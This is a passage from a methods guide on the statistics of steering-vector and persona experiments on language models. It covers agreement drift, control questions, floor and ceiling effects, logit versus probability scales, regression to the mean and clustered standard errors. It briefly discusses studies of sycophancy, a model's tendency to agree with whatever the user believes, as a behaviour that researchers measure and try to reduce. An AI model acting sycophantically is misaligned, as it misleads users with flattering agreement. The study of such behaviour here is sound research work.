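The formula does not depend on how far the statements move. If only one moves, $t$ is 1, so a single statement can't produce a significant result by this test. With 40 statements, it is enough for four to move, which gives a $t$ of 2.08, just above the threshold of 2.02. The average really has changed in that case, even though 36 of the statements have not.

The results of Ahn and colleagues show a similar pattern. The model recovered a person-by-statement part worth 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 questions outside the policy task. The stable part available to recover was about equally large in both sets. The overall recovery of a tenth therefore averages moderate success on the policy questions and almost complete failure on the others.

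Opposite movements also occur in real steering experiments. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector that should favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B-PT, a small open-weight model from Google. On questions from the BBQ and SafetyBench benchmarks, the vector instead favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, whether correct or wrong. The average effect of such a vector depends on the mix of questions, and with some mixes it would be close to zero. Questionnaire items, unlike these questions, have no correct answers, but if steering strengthens existing preferences there too, agreement would rise where it was already high and fall where it was low, and the mean might hardly move.

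A plot of the change for each statement would show all of these patterns, as would separate slopes for each statement. An easier check is to recalculate the average with each statement left out in turn. If the result depends on one or two statements, the researcher should name them.

### A drift towards "yes"

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in human surveys. A steering vector might similarly make a model more inclined to say "yes" or "agree" without affecting the trait being measured. If agreeing counts as agreeable for all 40 statements in the example data set, a drift toward agreement of 0.03 points per unit of coefficient would be enough to produce the observed slope. Plotting the statements separately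 would not expose the drift, because it would raise the scores for all of them.

The traditional precaution is to include reversed statements, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. Suppose steering changes the trait by $t$ points and adds a drift of $d$ points towards agreement. After the researcher has reversed the scale for the reversed statements, the changes in score are

$$\Delta_{\text{ordinary}} = t + d, \qquad \Delta_{\text{reversed}} = t - d.$$

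Half the sum of the two changes is therefore the change in the trait, and half the difference is the drift. If scores on ordinary statements rise by 0.16 points and scores on reversed ones fall by 0.04, the trait has changed by 0.06 and the drift is 0.10. If the numbers of ordinary and reversed statements are unequal, drift distorts the overall average. With 30 ordinary statements and 10 reversed, the average would rise by 0.11, almost twice the change in the trait.

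This calculation assumes that the drift is equally strong for both kinds of statement and that both measure the trait equally well, which is doubtful when the reversed statements contain awkward negations. It also does not detect drift towards the middle of the scale. A strongly steered model may answer nearly at random, so its average on every statement approaches 3. A model that started out agreeable would then appear to become less agreeable on both ordinary and reversed statements.

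### Presenting both stances

Buchan applied the same idea to opinions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Researchers usually test a vector meant to reduce it by checking whether the model agrees with users less, but a vector that makes the model disagree with everything would also pass that test. Buchan therefore wrote two opposing statements for each of 25 topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, and presented each one as the user's opinion to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024.

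The second stance was useful even before any steering because it helped distinguish sycophancy from a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and mostly disagreed with users who preferred movies, so it had a stable preference for books. On seven topics, it agreed with both sides.

Steering reduced agreement on those seven topics by 89%, from an initial rate of 93%. It also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, from an initial rate of 96%, so the vector was not specific to sycophancy. Buchan also rejects the idea that the vector reduced all agreement equally, because the reductions differed despite similar initial rates.

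That second inference is weaker than it looks, because agreement rates near 100% can correspond to very different logits. Shifting every answer 5 logits towards "no" would lower agreement from 93% to 8%, but from 99.9% only to 87%. Those are relative reductions of 91% and 13%, close to what Buchan found. The 96% average for true statements may well include answers the model was nearly certain of.

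The general drift also depended on the prompt. Buchan's main prompt asked the model to act as a friend in casual conversation. At half the steering coefficient, the vector reduced agreement with true statements by 3% under that prompt, but by 30% under a neutral one. If the control uses a different prompt from the main test, it may therefore give a misleading estimate of the drift.

### Unrelated yes-or-no questions

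Many questions have no natural opposite, so researchers measure the drift with questions unrelated to the trait. Studies of introspection have used such controls most thoroughly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "dust" and "poetry" to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected an "injected thought". Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings, and reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without a vector. When Lindsey added the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", the share of "yes" answers did not rise.

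Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, got the opposite result with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose apparent detection of injected thoughts was entirely a drift towards "yes". For 40 combinations of layer and steering strength, they measured how much the logit difference between "yes" and "no" rose on the question about injected thoughts and on questions like "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" The two rises had a correlation of 0.999, which would also be possible if one were consistently twice the other, but their average difference was only −0.006 logits.

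Hahami and colleagues then replaced the yes-or-no question with a forced choice. They added the vector to one of several numbered sentences and asked the model which one, so a preference for "yes" could not raise its score. With the best layer and strength, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a version with ten sentences, its accuracy averaged 16.8% across all settings, compared with 10% for guessing. The model may therefore have had some ability that the original question could not measure, but mostly under favourable settings.

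Control questions can also fail because they are too easy. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used four kinds of control question with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. Steering changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with an obvious answer, whether that answer was "yes" or "no". On matters of taste, such as pineapple on pizza, the probability changed by up to 8.0 points. On questions that many people get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it changed more than on questions about introspection, where the largest change was 39.1 points.

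An obvious factual question is a poor control when the outcome is a probability, because the model starts so close to 0% or 100% that even a strong push barely changes it. Hahami and colleagues could detect the drift with such questions because they measured logits. Questionnaire statements usually have no obvious answer, so questions on which the model is undecided are more relevant controls.

The topic of the control questions also matters. Lederman and Mahowald put 20 general questions to two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and like Lindsey they found little drift towards "yes". The steered Qwen said in only 0.4% of trials that humans can breathe underwater. They then wrote controls that resembled the main question, such as whether someone had injected a thought into another model. The steered models had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers they said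 "yes" about it as often as they did about themselves. At one of the settings most favourable to introspection, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

At the favourable settings, these rates stayed below the rate at which Qwen reported injected thoughts in itself, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains. They withdrew a stronger claim from an earlier version of the paper. Their question about the other model used a much longer prompt than their question about the model itself, and when they lengthened the prompt about the model itself to match, reports of injected thoughts fell for that question too.

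These results suggest that a study of agreeableness should use control statements that are unrelated to agreeableness, have the same format and similar length as the test statements, and leave the unsteered model undecided. For example, "I prefer mornings to evenings" would be a better control than "The Moon is made of cheese".

### Ninety-five survey questions and one average

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, provide a good test of these distinctions because their main survey result is a single pooled number. They computed a "consciousness vector" from texts that affirm or deny that an AI is conscious, and added it to three open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, about religion, values, feelings,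 hope and freedom. For each question the researchers compared the model's answers with those of Americans using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL} = \sum_k h_k \ln\frac{h_k}{m_k},$$

where $h_k$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ and $m_k$ is the model's share. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. Steering reduced it by 0.828 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.695 to 0.962 and a p-value below 0.001.

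The p-value comes from a regression with a separate intercept for each model and each question, and with standard errors clustered by model-question combination. This treats the 285 combinations as independent, although the three models may well respond similarly to the same question. Five pairs of questions are also nearly identical. For instance, "I'm always optimistic about my future" appears under both feelings and hope.

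Neither problem changes the conclusion. The confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.068, and if the three models had responded identically, the correct standard error would be $\sqrt{3}$ times as large, or 0.118. Even then, the reduction would be seven standard errors from zero. The average therefore fell for questions of this kind, at least in these three models.

It is less clear what the fall means. It was not confined to one topic, since the averages for the five topics range from 0.60 to 1.42. Kim and colleagues also plot a point for every question, which can reveal whether a few of them moved much more than the rest. But the plot shows the change in endorsement, or how far the answers moved towards belief, hope or whatever the question measures. A model can move towards belief and overshoot people's answers, so readers can't use the plot to count the questions on which divergence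 fell.

The divergence can also fall merely because a model becomes less certain. Suppose 70% of people answer "yes" to a question and the model says "yes" with a probability of 99%. The divergence is 0.78. If steering lowers that probability to 90%, the divergence falls to 0.15, although the model's preferred answer is the same as before. That reduction of 0.62 is three quarters of the average that Kim and colleagues report. (They smoothed the distributions slightly, which would make it somewhat smaller.)

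Another possible explanation is that steering made the models more likely to say "yes" to any question. On belief in life after death, scored from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", steering moved the models from −0.73 to 0.53, while Americans average 0.61. When most people lean towards "yes", a model that says "yes" to everything becomes more human-like. The questionnaire does contain reversed statements, such as "I'm inclined to feel I'm a failure", and Kim and colleagues write that responses moved in a positive direction "across all items". If that is true of each reversed statement, the steered models must have disagreed more with those statements, so a drift towards agreement can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers don't report results for ordinary and reversed statements separately, and they report no yes-or-no controls. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell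 by only about 2 percentage points, which shows that the models still functioned, but a test with lettered options can't reveal a preference for "yes".

In another questionnaire from the same study, the models rated from 0 to 10 how far various things have minds, intentions or emotions. Without steering, the average ratings ranged from 1.9 for technology such as cars and television sets to 7.0 for humans. With steering, the averages for technology, chatbots, mountains and oceans, animals, humans and the model itself were all between 6.8 and 7.5. The vector may have made the models attribute minds to everything, or it may have made them answer about 7 to any question on this scale. Asking the steered models a control question, such as how far a mountain can swim, would help to distinguish these explanations.

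## Pooling across baselines and the choice of scale

Researchers use "baseline" for two things. It can mean a statement's starting level, such as a 95% probability of agreeing before any steering. It can also mean the reference condition, which may be the unsteered model or the model with no persona, a neutral system prompt or a random steering vector. Both matter for pooling, because a statement's starting level limits how far agreement can rise or fall, and pooling answers from different reference conditions can produce an effect that is absent within each condition.

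### Floors and ceilings

If a model already rates a statement 4.9 out of 5, steering can raise the rating by at most 0.1 points. This is called a ceiling effect, and the same limit at the bottom of the scale is called a floor effect. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that models' openness scores were so high before steering that they had little room to rise.

On the probability scale, the ceiling shrinks effects well before probabilities reach 1. A small shift of $\Delta m$ logits changes a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\Delta m$, which is largest at $p = 0.50$ and falls towards 0 and 1.

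| Starting probability | After a shift of 0.2 logits | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.830 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.959 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.2 |

A vector that adds 0.2 logits to every statement will seem to work more than five times as well at a baseline probability of 0.50 as at 0.95, so the average change in probability depends on how many statements the questionnaire includes at each baseline.

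Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered two open-weight models towards 53 traits, such as empathy and sarcasm, and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points with it, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They conclude that steering mostly amplifies departures from a model's default behaviour and hardly affects the defaults.

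A trait that starts at 92 can't gain more than 8 points, however well its steering vector works. Steering in the opposite direction would have left such traits plenty of room to move, but Zeng and colleagues used only positive coefficients. They also report that the unsteered score alone predicts the category of 92.5% of traits in one model and 88.5% in the other. Some of this accuracy is expected, because the categories are defined partly by the unsteered score.

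### Interactions that depend on the scale

Steering interacts with the starting level if its effect is larger at some levels than at others. In the table above, it does so when the effect is measured in probabilities but not when it is measured in logits.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the problem with an imaginary memory experiment. People recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, and the probability of recall falls more in one condition than in the other. This does not show that people forget faster in that condition, because psychologists care about recall only as a reflection of the quality of the information in memory, and they rarely know the curve that connects the two. Loftus drew four possible curves. Information declined faster in the same condition under two of them, equally in both conditions under the third, and faster in the other condition under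 the fourth.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow an everyday example from Loftus. On a 100 km trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. The absence of an interaction is therefore no safer to interpret than its presence. For example, if steering raises two statements by 4 percentage points each, one from 0.50 and the other from 0.95, the shifts are 0.16 and 1.65 logits.

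Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If steering raises agreement with one statement and lowers it with another, it does so on every scale that keeps the answers in the same order. Loftus calls this a crossover interaction. So a finding that a steering vector backfires on some statements is more secure than a finding that it works better on some than on others.

### Logit and ordinal models

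A logit model assumes that steering adds the same number of logits at every starting level:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a_i + b x.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of agreeing with statement $i$, $a_i$ is its starting level in logits and $x$ is the steering coefficient. Near-certain answers no longer make the effect $b$ look small, and an interaction appears only if the statements respond differently in logits. Researchers who can read the logits directly, as Braun did, get the same benefit without fitting this model.

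The ceiling partly returns when probabilities are estimated from sampled answers. If all 20 answers agree with a statement, the observed probability of agreement is 1 and its logit is infinite. A common correction adds half an answer to each count, which gives a logit of $\ln(20.5/0.5) = 3.7$. Statements with true probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 will usually both get this score, although their true logits differ by 2.3.

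For ratings from 1 to 5, researchers can use an ordinal model such as the ordered logit. It assumes a continuous hidden scale, which four thresholds $c_1$ to $c_4$ divide into the five ratings:

$$\ln\frac{P(y_i > k)}{P(y_i \le k)} = a_i + b x - c_k.$$

The thresholds come from the data, so the researcher need not assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Averaging ratings assumes equal steps, and this assumption can determine the sign of a result. Suppose steering moves 20% of the answers to one statement from 2 to 3, and 10% of the answers to another from 5 to 4. With equal steps, the average over the two statements rises by 0.05 points. If the step from 4 to 5 is three times as large as the step from 2 to 3, the average falls by 0.05.

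Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, checked how often such reversals are possible in economics. They reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing and could reverse the sign of about 25% of the results by spacing the answer options differently within plausible limits. When they allowed any spacing that kept the options in order, the share rose to about 60%. Results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were fragile even under plausible spacings. Of the results significant at the 0.1% level, roughly 95% remained significant at the 5% level under any spacing. The plausible limits come from experiments in which people used scales fairly evenly, and language models may not use them that way.

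Ordinal models don't fully solve the problem. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that very similar concerns apply to the ordered logit, which replaces the assumption of equal steps with one about how answers are distributed on the hidden scale. But a poor match between model and scale is worse, and Domingue et al. (2022) warn that it tends to produce interactions that don't exist.

### The case for probabilities

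A reasonable objection to the logit scale is that users see answers, not logits, and will hardly notice whether a model agrees with them 95% or 96% of the time. Sociologists have argued for years about whether to judge effects in logits or probabilities. In 2018 the editors of the *American Sociological Review* told contributors not to judge interactions by the coefficients of logit models, and declared the question settled. *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities* quotes the guideline and disagrees with it.

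*Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017), a post on the blog Data Colada, distinguishes mechanical from conceptual interactions using the example of buying a house. If someone loves the kitchen enough to buy the house anyway, nice closets barely change the probability of buying. This interaction is mechanical, because it happens to any two features near a ceiling. The interaction would be conceptual if loving the kitchen made the buyer value closets more or less. Logit coefficients capture only the conceptual kind, whereas changes in probability include both, and the two measures can have opposite signs.

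The choice of scale can matter even far from the ceiling. *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes* calculates the share of Black men stopped by police who would have their vehicles searched if race and sex did not interact. The share is 9.2% under a linear model, 12.2% under a probit model (a close relative of the logit), 13.6% under a logit model and 14.2% under a model of log-probabilities. The actual share was 15.6%, so all four models imply a positive interaction. If it had been 12.2%, the interaction would have been positive under the linear model, zero under the probit model and negative under the other two.

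The right scale depends on the claim, and reporting both takes little space. A developer who wants to know how many more users will get a sycophantic answer should look at probabilities. A researcher who claims that a vector acts more strongly on some statements than on others should use logits, because the ceiling on probabilities may account for the whole difference. Probabilities can also make important changes look small. An increase in a harmful behaviour from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, but it is the same shift in logits as an increase from 50% to 91%.

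### Starting levels in a steerability benchmark

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) considered starting levels when they benchmarked how far prompts can change a model's persona. They put principles such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" into the system prompt, then asked whether the model would say other statements about the same trait. The six models they tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, often started far from neutral and were easier to steer in one direction than in the other. In many cases, the easier direction was away from the trait.

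The skewed starting levels could have caused some of this asymmetry. In simplified form, if $p_0$ is the share of answers that express the trait without steering and $p_k$ the share with $k$ principles, the index for steering towards the trait is

$$\gamma^+ = \frac{(1-p_0)-(1-p_k)}{1-0} = p_k - p_0.$$

(The actual index compares whole distributions, but it also divides by the full distance between the two extremes.) A model that starts at 0.8 can score at most 0.2 for steering towards the trait but up to 0.8 for steering away from it, so it would look asymmetric even if it responded equally well to both kinds of prompt.

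Newer evidence suggests that starting levels are only a small part of the explanation, at least for moral choices. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two options, such as which of two groups to save. They added a cue, usually a single sentence, in favour of one option or the other and measured the shift in logits. Among cases whose starting level was not significantly different from 50%, about 40% were still significantly easier to push one way than the other on two of the three benchmarks, and 8.8% were on the third. Across all 1,498 cases, how far the starting level was from 50% explained about 17% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry.

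### Regression to the mean

When researchers plot each statement's change against its starting level, the points often slope downwards, which means statements with high starting levels rose less than others or fell. A ceiling can cause this, but so can noise, even if steering has no effect.

Suppose a statement has a true level $a$. The unsteered run gives $u = a + e$ and the steered run gives $v = a + e'$, where $e$ and $e'$ are independent errors of equal variance. The change is $v - u = e' - e$. As *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* explains for brain-stimulation experiments, the error $e$ enters the starting level and the change with opposite signs. If $k$ is the share of the variance in observed starting levels that is due to noise, then

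$$\text{slope} = -k, \qquad \text{correlation} = -\sqrt{k/2}.$$

This is regression to the mean. A statement that scored high partly by luck will probably score lower next time. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, give the extreme case of two unrelated measurements with equal variance ($k = 1$), where the correlation between baseline and change is −0.71. They also note that many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported stronger effects in patients with very high initial pressure, but this pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis.

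In the example data set, noise accounts for only 1.2% of the variance in starting levels, and the spurious correlation is −0.08, too small to matter. With one answer per cell instead of 20, it would be −0.32, just strong enough to be significant with 40 statements. The spurious correlation is also stronger when starting levels are similar. If the researcher keeps only statements on which the model is undecided, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in starting levels, the correlation is −0.35 even with 20 answers per cell.

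The remedy is to run the unsteered model twice, using one run for the starting levels and the other to calculate the changes. The errors on the two axes are then independent, and the spurious correlation disappears. Chiolero and colleagues point out that noise in the starting levels still flattens any real relationship towards zero. If the researcher knows $k$, which two unsteered runs make it possible to estimate, a method due to Blomqvist corrects the slope from a single baseline run:

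$$b_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{b_{\text{observed}} + k}{1-k}.$$

With one answer per cell and no real effect, $b_{\text{observed}}$ is −0.2 on average and $k$ is 0.2, so the corrected slope is zero.

A second baseline run also shows how much regression to the mean contributes, since any relationship between the first run and the change to the second must be spurious. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* used this check for drugs that treat exercise-induced narrowing of the airways. The slope was −0.153 between two placebo tests and −0.691 between placebo and drug, so regression to the mean explained less than a quarter of the relationship.

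The example data set needs no second run, because its coefficients are symmetric around zero. The fitted slope for statement $i$ is $\sum_j x_j \bar{y}_{ij} / \sum_j x_j^2$, where $\bar{y}_{ij}$ is the average answer at coefficient $x_j$. The unsteered answers have $x_j = 0$ and do not affect the slope, so the researcher can safely plot the slopes against the unsteered averages. Zeng and colleagues plotted each trait's unsteered score against a gain calculated from that same score. They kept the individual scores, which are needed to estimate the noise, for only 22 of the 53 traits.

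The asymmetries that Blandfort and colleagues measured have a similar weakness. If $L_0$, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the logits of choosing option B without a cue and with cues towards A and B, the asymmetry is $L_A + L_B - 2L_0$, so an error in the baseline counts twice. Noise in the baseline would therefore make models seem easier to push away from their initial preference than further towards it. This pattern appeared on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, where the correlation between baseline and asymmetry was −0.37. Noise is probably not the main reason, because a repeat of the BBQ baselines differed from the original by only 1.7 percentage points on average. On life-and-death dilemmas the correlation was +0.26, opposite in sign to what noise would produce. For everyday dilemmas the paper gives −0.36 in one place and 0.07 in another.

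Subtracting the starting level is also not enough when a researcher steers the model on only one of two sets of statements. If the steered set scored low by chance in the unsteered run, it will appear to rise even if steering has no effect. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, recommend a regression that predicts the final score from both the starting score and the treatment.

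### Mixing reference conditions

Suppose a model rates a statement 3.2 on average without a system prompt and 3.6 with one that describes an ordinary person. Steering has no effect in either condition. The researcher collected the answers in several batches, and the two conditions have unequal numbers of answers at each coefficient.

| Steering coefficient | No system prompt: answers | Mean | Neutral persona: answers | Mean | Pooled mean |
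|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 300 | 3.2 | 100 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 200 | 3.2 | 200 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.2 | 300 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The pooled answers have a slope of 0.1 points per unit of coefficient, more than three times the slope observed in the example data set. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the pooled slope is about five standard errors from zero.

The spurious slope equals the difference between the two conditions multiplied by the rate at which their mix changes. Here the share of answers with the neutral persona rises by 0.25 per unit of the coefficient, so the spurious slope is $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$. The slope can be even larger when the two conditions use different coefficients than when they only have different numbers of answers at each coefficient. If the researcher had used only −1 and 0 without a system prompt and only 0 and 1 with the persona,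 with equal numbers of answers in each cell, the spurious slope would be 0.2.

The simplest fix is to estimate the slope separately within each reference condition and then average the slopes. The researcher can also fit one regression to all the answers,

$$y = a + dz + bx + gzx + e,$$

where $z$ is 0 without a system prompt and 1 with the persona. The term $d$ absorbs the difference in level, $b$ is the slope without a system prompt, and $g$ is the difference between the two slopes. The estimate of $g$ is imprecise. With equal amounts of data, its standard error is twice that of the average slope, so a $g$ that isn't significant is weak evidence that steering works equally well in both conditions. Like any interaction, $g$ may also depend on the scale.

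Collecting the same number of answers in every cell prevents the problem. The pooled slope is then exactly the average of the two slopes, but it can still hide a difference between them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), models chose between two tasks while the researchers steered the activations for one of them. When both tasks were harmless, steering in favour of a task raised the probability of choosing it to only about 0.5 under the default Assistant, but to more than 0.7 under an "evil" persona. The limit of 0.5 can't be a ceiling effect, because it is far from the top of the scale. When both tasks were harmful, the persona made little difference.

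Sometimes part of the baseline is unusable. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compares persona prompts with a baseline on a 30-item questionnaire, changing only the system prompt. The researchers normally combined answers from a forward and a reversed answer scale, but without a persona, Qwen3-8B failed an attention check on the reversed scale. They therefore compared persona and baseline on the forward scale only. Comparing a persona average over both scales with a baseline from one would have mixed the effect of the persona with that of the scale. On the forward scale, describing a Nordic survey respondent reduced their measure of the remaining gap by 77%.

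### One baseline for several conditions

Researchers often compare several personas or vectors with a single baseline. If $P_j$ is the average score under persona $j$ and $B$ the baseline average, the estimated effects are $P_1 - B$, $P_2 - B$ and so on. They all contain the same error in $B$. With independent errors of variance $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, the correlation between any two estimated effects is

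$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_B^2},$$

which is 0.5 when the variances are equal.

If five personas have no effect, all five will still seem to raise the score when their shared baseline happens to be the lowest of the six averages, which has a probability of one in six. With a separate baseline for each persona, the probability would be one in 32. A finding that all five personas increased agreeableness may therefore reflect a single baseline that was low by chance. If each average has a standard error of 0.05 and the baseline is 0.10 too low, the chance that at least one of the five shows a significant positive effect is about 70%.

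Separate baselines remove the correlation between comparisons but require many more answers. Collecting extra answers for a shared baseline is more efficient. For a fixed total, comparisons with the baseline are most precise when it has $\sqrt{m}$ times as many answers as each of the $m$ conditions. With five personas, that is 2.2 times as many, and the correlation falls to 0.31. Comparisons between two personas avoid this problem because the baseline cancels.

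Blandfort and colleagues used each baseline for seven kinds of cue in two directions. If a model happened to choose one group too rarely in the baseline, all seven cues towards that group would look stronger and all seven against it would look weaker. When they reran the baselines for the models without reasoning, the results on the life-and-death dilemmas moved by 1.1 percentage points on average, while the cues had an average effect of 15.0 points. Chance error in a baseline can't account for effects of that size, but it could easily produce a consistent shift of one or two points.

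## Clustering by statement: standard errors and mixed models

If every statement has the same number of answers at every coefficient, researchers can account for the dependence between answers to the same statement by analysing one slope per statement. When the numbers differ, clustered standard errors and mixed models can account for this dependence, but only if researchers set them up correctly. One common kind of mixed model overstates the evidence more than an analysis that ignores which statement each answer belongs to.

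### Clustered standard errors

Reading tests for language models have a similar structure to repeated answers, because they ask several questions about each passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller treats the questions about one passage as a cluster and calculates the standard error of the average score as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{\sum_c\sum_{i\neq j}u_{ic}\,u_{jc}}{n^2}}.$$

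Here $n$ is the total number of scores, and $u_{ic}$ is score $i$ in cluster $c$ minus the average of all scores. The SE on the right is the naive standard error, which treats all scores as independent. The sum multiplies the $u$ values of every pair of different scores in the same cluster and adds the products. If scores in a cluster tend to be high together or low together, the products are mostly positive and the clustered standard error is larger than the naive one. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the two standard errors are about equal.

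Suppose a model rates one statement 4 and 4 and another 2 and 2. The average is 3, and the naive standard error is 0.58. For each pair of ratings of the same statement, the clustered formula multiplies their deviations from the average, which gives 1 for both statements here. It counts each pair in both orders, so the products sum to 4. Dividing by $4^2$ gives 0.25, which raises the variance from 0.33 to 0.58 and the standard error to 0.76. Treating the two statement averages as two observations gives a standard error of 1.00. The clustered standard error is still too small because the formula works well only with many clusters.

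Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Scores per cluster | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | about 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (exam questions about passages) | about 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (maths problems in ten languages) | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

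Standard errors are in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratio depends on the size of the clusters and the correlation within them. The design effect formula gives correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 for the three ratios. Repeated answers to a questionnaire statement form larger clusters with higher correlations. For the average level in the example data set, with 140 answers per statement and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio would be 10.6.

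### Paired differences

Researchers are usually more interested in a change than in an average level. When the same statements appear with and without steering, their levels cancel, and Miller gives the standard error of the average difference as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the statements' scores in conditions A and B. In the example data set, the average over statements has a standard error of 0.159 at a coefficient of 0 and 0.161 at 1.5. If the researcher treated the two averages as unrelated, their difference would have a standard error of 0.226. The correlation is 0.977, however, and the paired standard error is only 0.034.

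By this formula, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally precise averages halves the variance of their difference, although Miller's own example gives a reduction of one third.

Statements can also come in groups, such as several paraphrases of one idea or several statements about one topic. For a paired comparison of grouped statements, Miller gives

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j(d_{i,c}-\bar{d})(d_{j,c}-\bar{d})},$$

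where $d_{i,c}$ is the change in score for statement $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar{d}$ is the average change. This sum also multiplies each deviation by itself, so the formula needs no separate term for the naive standard error. In practice, the researcher adds up the deviations within each group, squares each group's total and adds the squares.

### The standard error of an average slope

With seven coefficients instead of two conditions, each statement's slope takes the place of its difference. In the example data set, the fitted slope of statement $i$ is $\hat{b}_i = \sum_j x_j\bar{y}_{ij}/\sum_j x_j^2$, where $\bar{y}_{ij}$ is its average answer at coefficient $x_j$. That average consists of the statement's level, its true slope times the coefficient, and leftover scatter:

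$$\bar{y}_{ij} = a_i + b_i x_j + \bar{e}_{ij}.$$

Because the coefficients add up to zero, the level $a_i$ cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{b}_i = b_i + \frac{\sum_j x_j\bar{e}_{ij}}{\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

If single answers to a prompt have standard deviation $\sigma$ and each cell has $m$ answers, the scatter $\bar{e}_{ij}$ has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The fraction then has variance $\sigma^2/(m\sum_j x_j^2)$. The true slopes vary between statements with standard deviation $\tau$, so averaging over $n$ statements gives

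$$\text{Var}(\bar{b}) = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nm\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

The numerator of the second term is the noise in the answers, and the denominator is the total spread of the coefficients, the sum of their squares over all answers. If the coefficients do not average zero, $x_j$ stands for the distance from their mean. In the example data set the total spread is $40 \times 20 \times 7 = 5{,}600$, which equals the number of answers only because the squared coefficients average 1.

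The two terms are 0.00025 and 0.000045, so differences between the statements' slopes account for 85% of the variance. More answers per cell or a wider range of coefficients would reduce only the remaining 15%.

A clustered standard error gives nearly the same result without fitting any slopes separately. If the researcher fits a single line to all 5,600 answers and clusters by statement, the formula simplifies in this balanced design to

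$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat{b}_i-\bar{b})^2}.$$

The ordinary standard error of an average of 40 slopes has $\sqrt{n(n-1)}$ in place of $n$, a difference of 1.3%.

### Three analyses of the example data set

A mixed model treats the statements' levels $a_i$ (random intercepts) and slopes $b_i$ (random slopes) as draws from normal distributions. The software estimates the mean and standard deviation of each distribution, and the mean of the slopes is the effect of steering. Many researchers include only random intercepts, which forces all statements to share one slope.

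The researcher could analyse the example data set in three ways:

- **Ignoring statements.** A single regression line treats the differences in level, the scatter of the answers and the differences in slope as noise. Their variances add up to $1.00 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 1.26$, and the standard error is $\sqrt{1.26/5600} = 0.0150$.
- **Statement intercepts only.** The model accounts for the differences in level, so the noise falls to 0.26 and the standard error to $\sqrt{0.26/5600} = 0.0068$.
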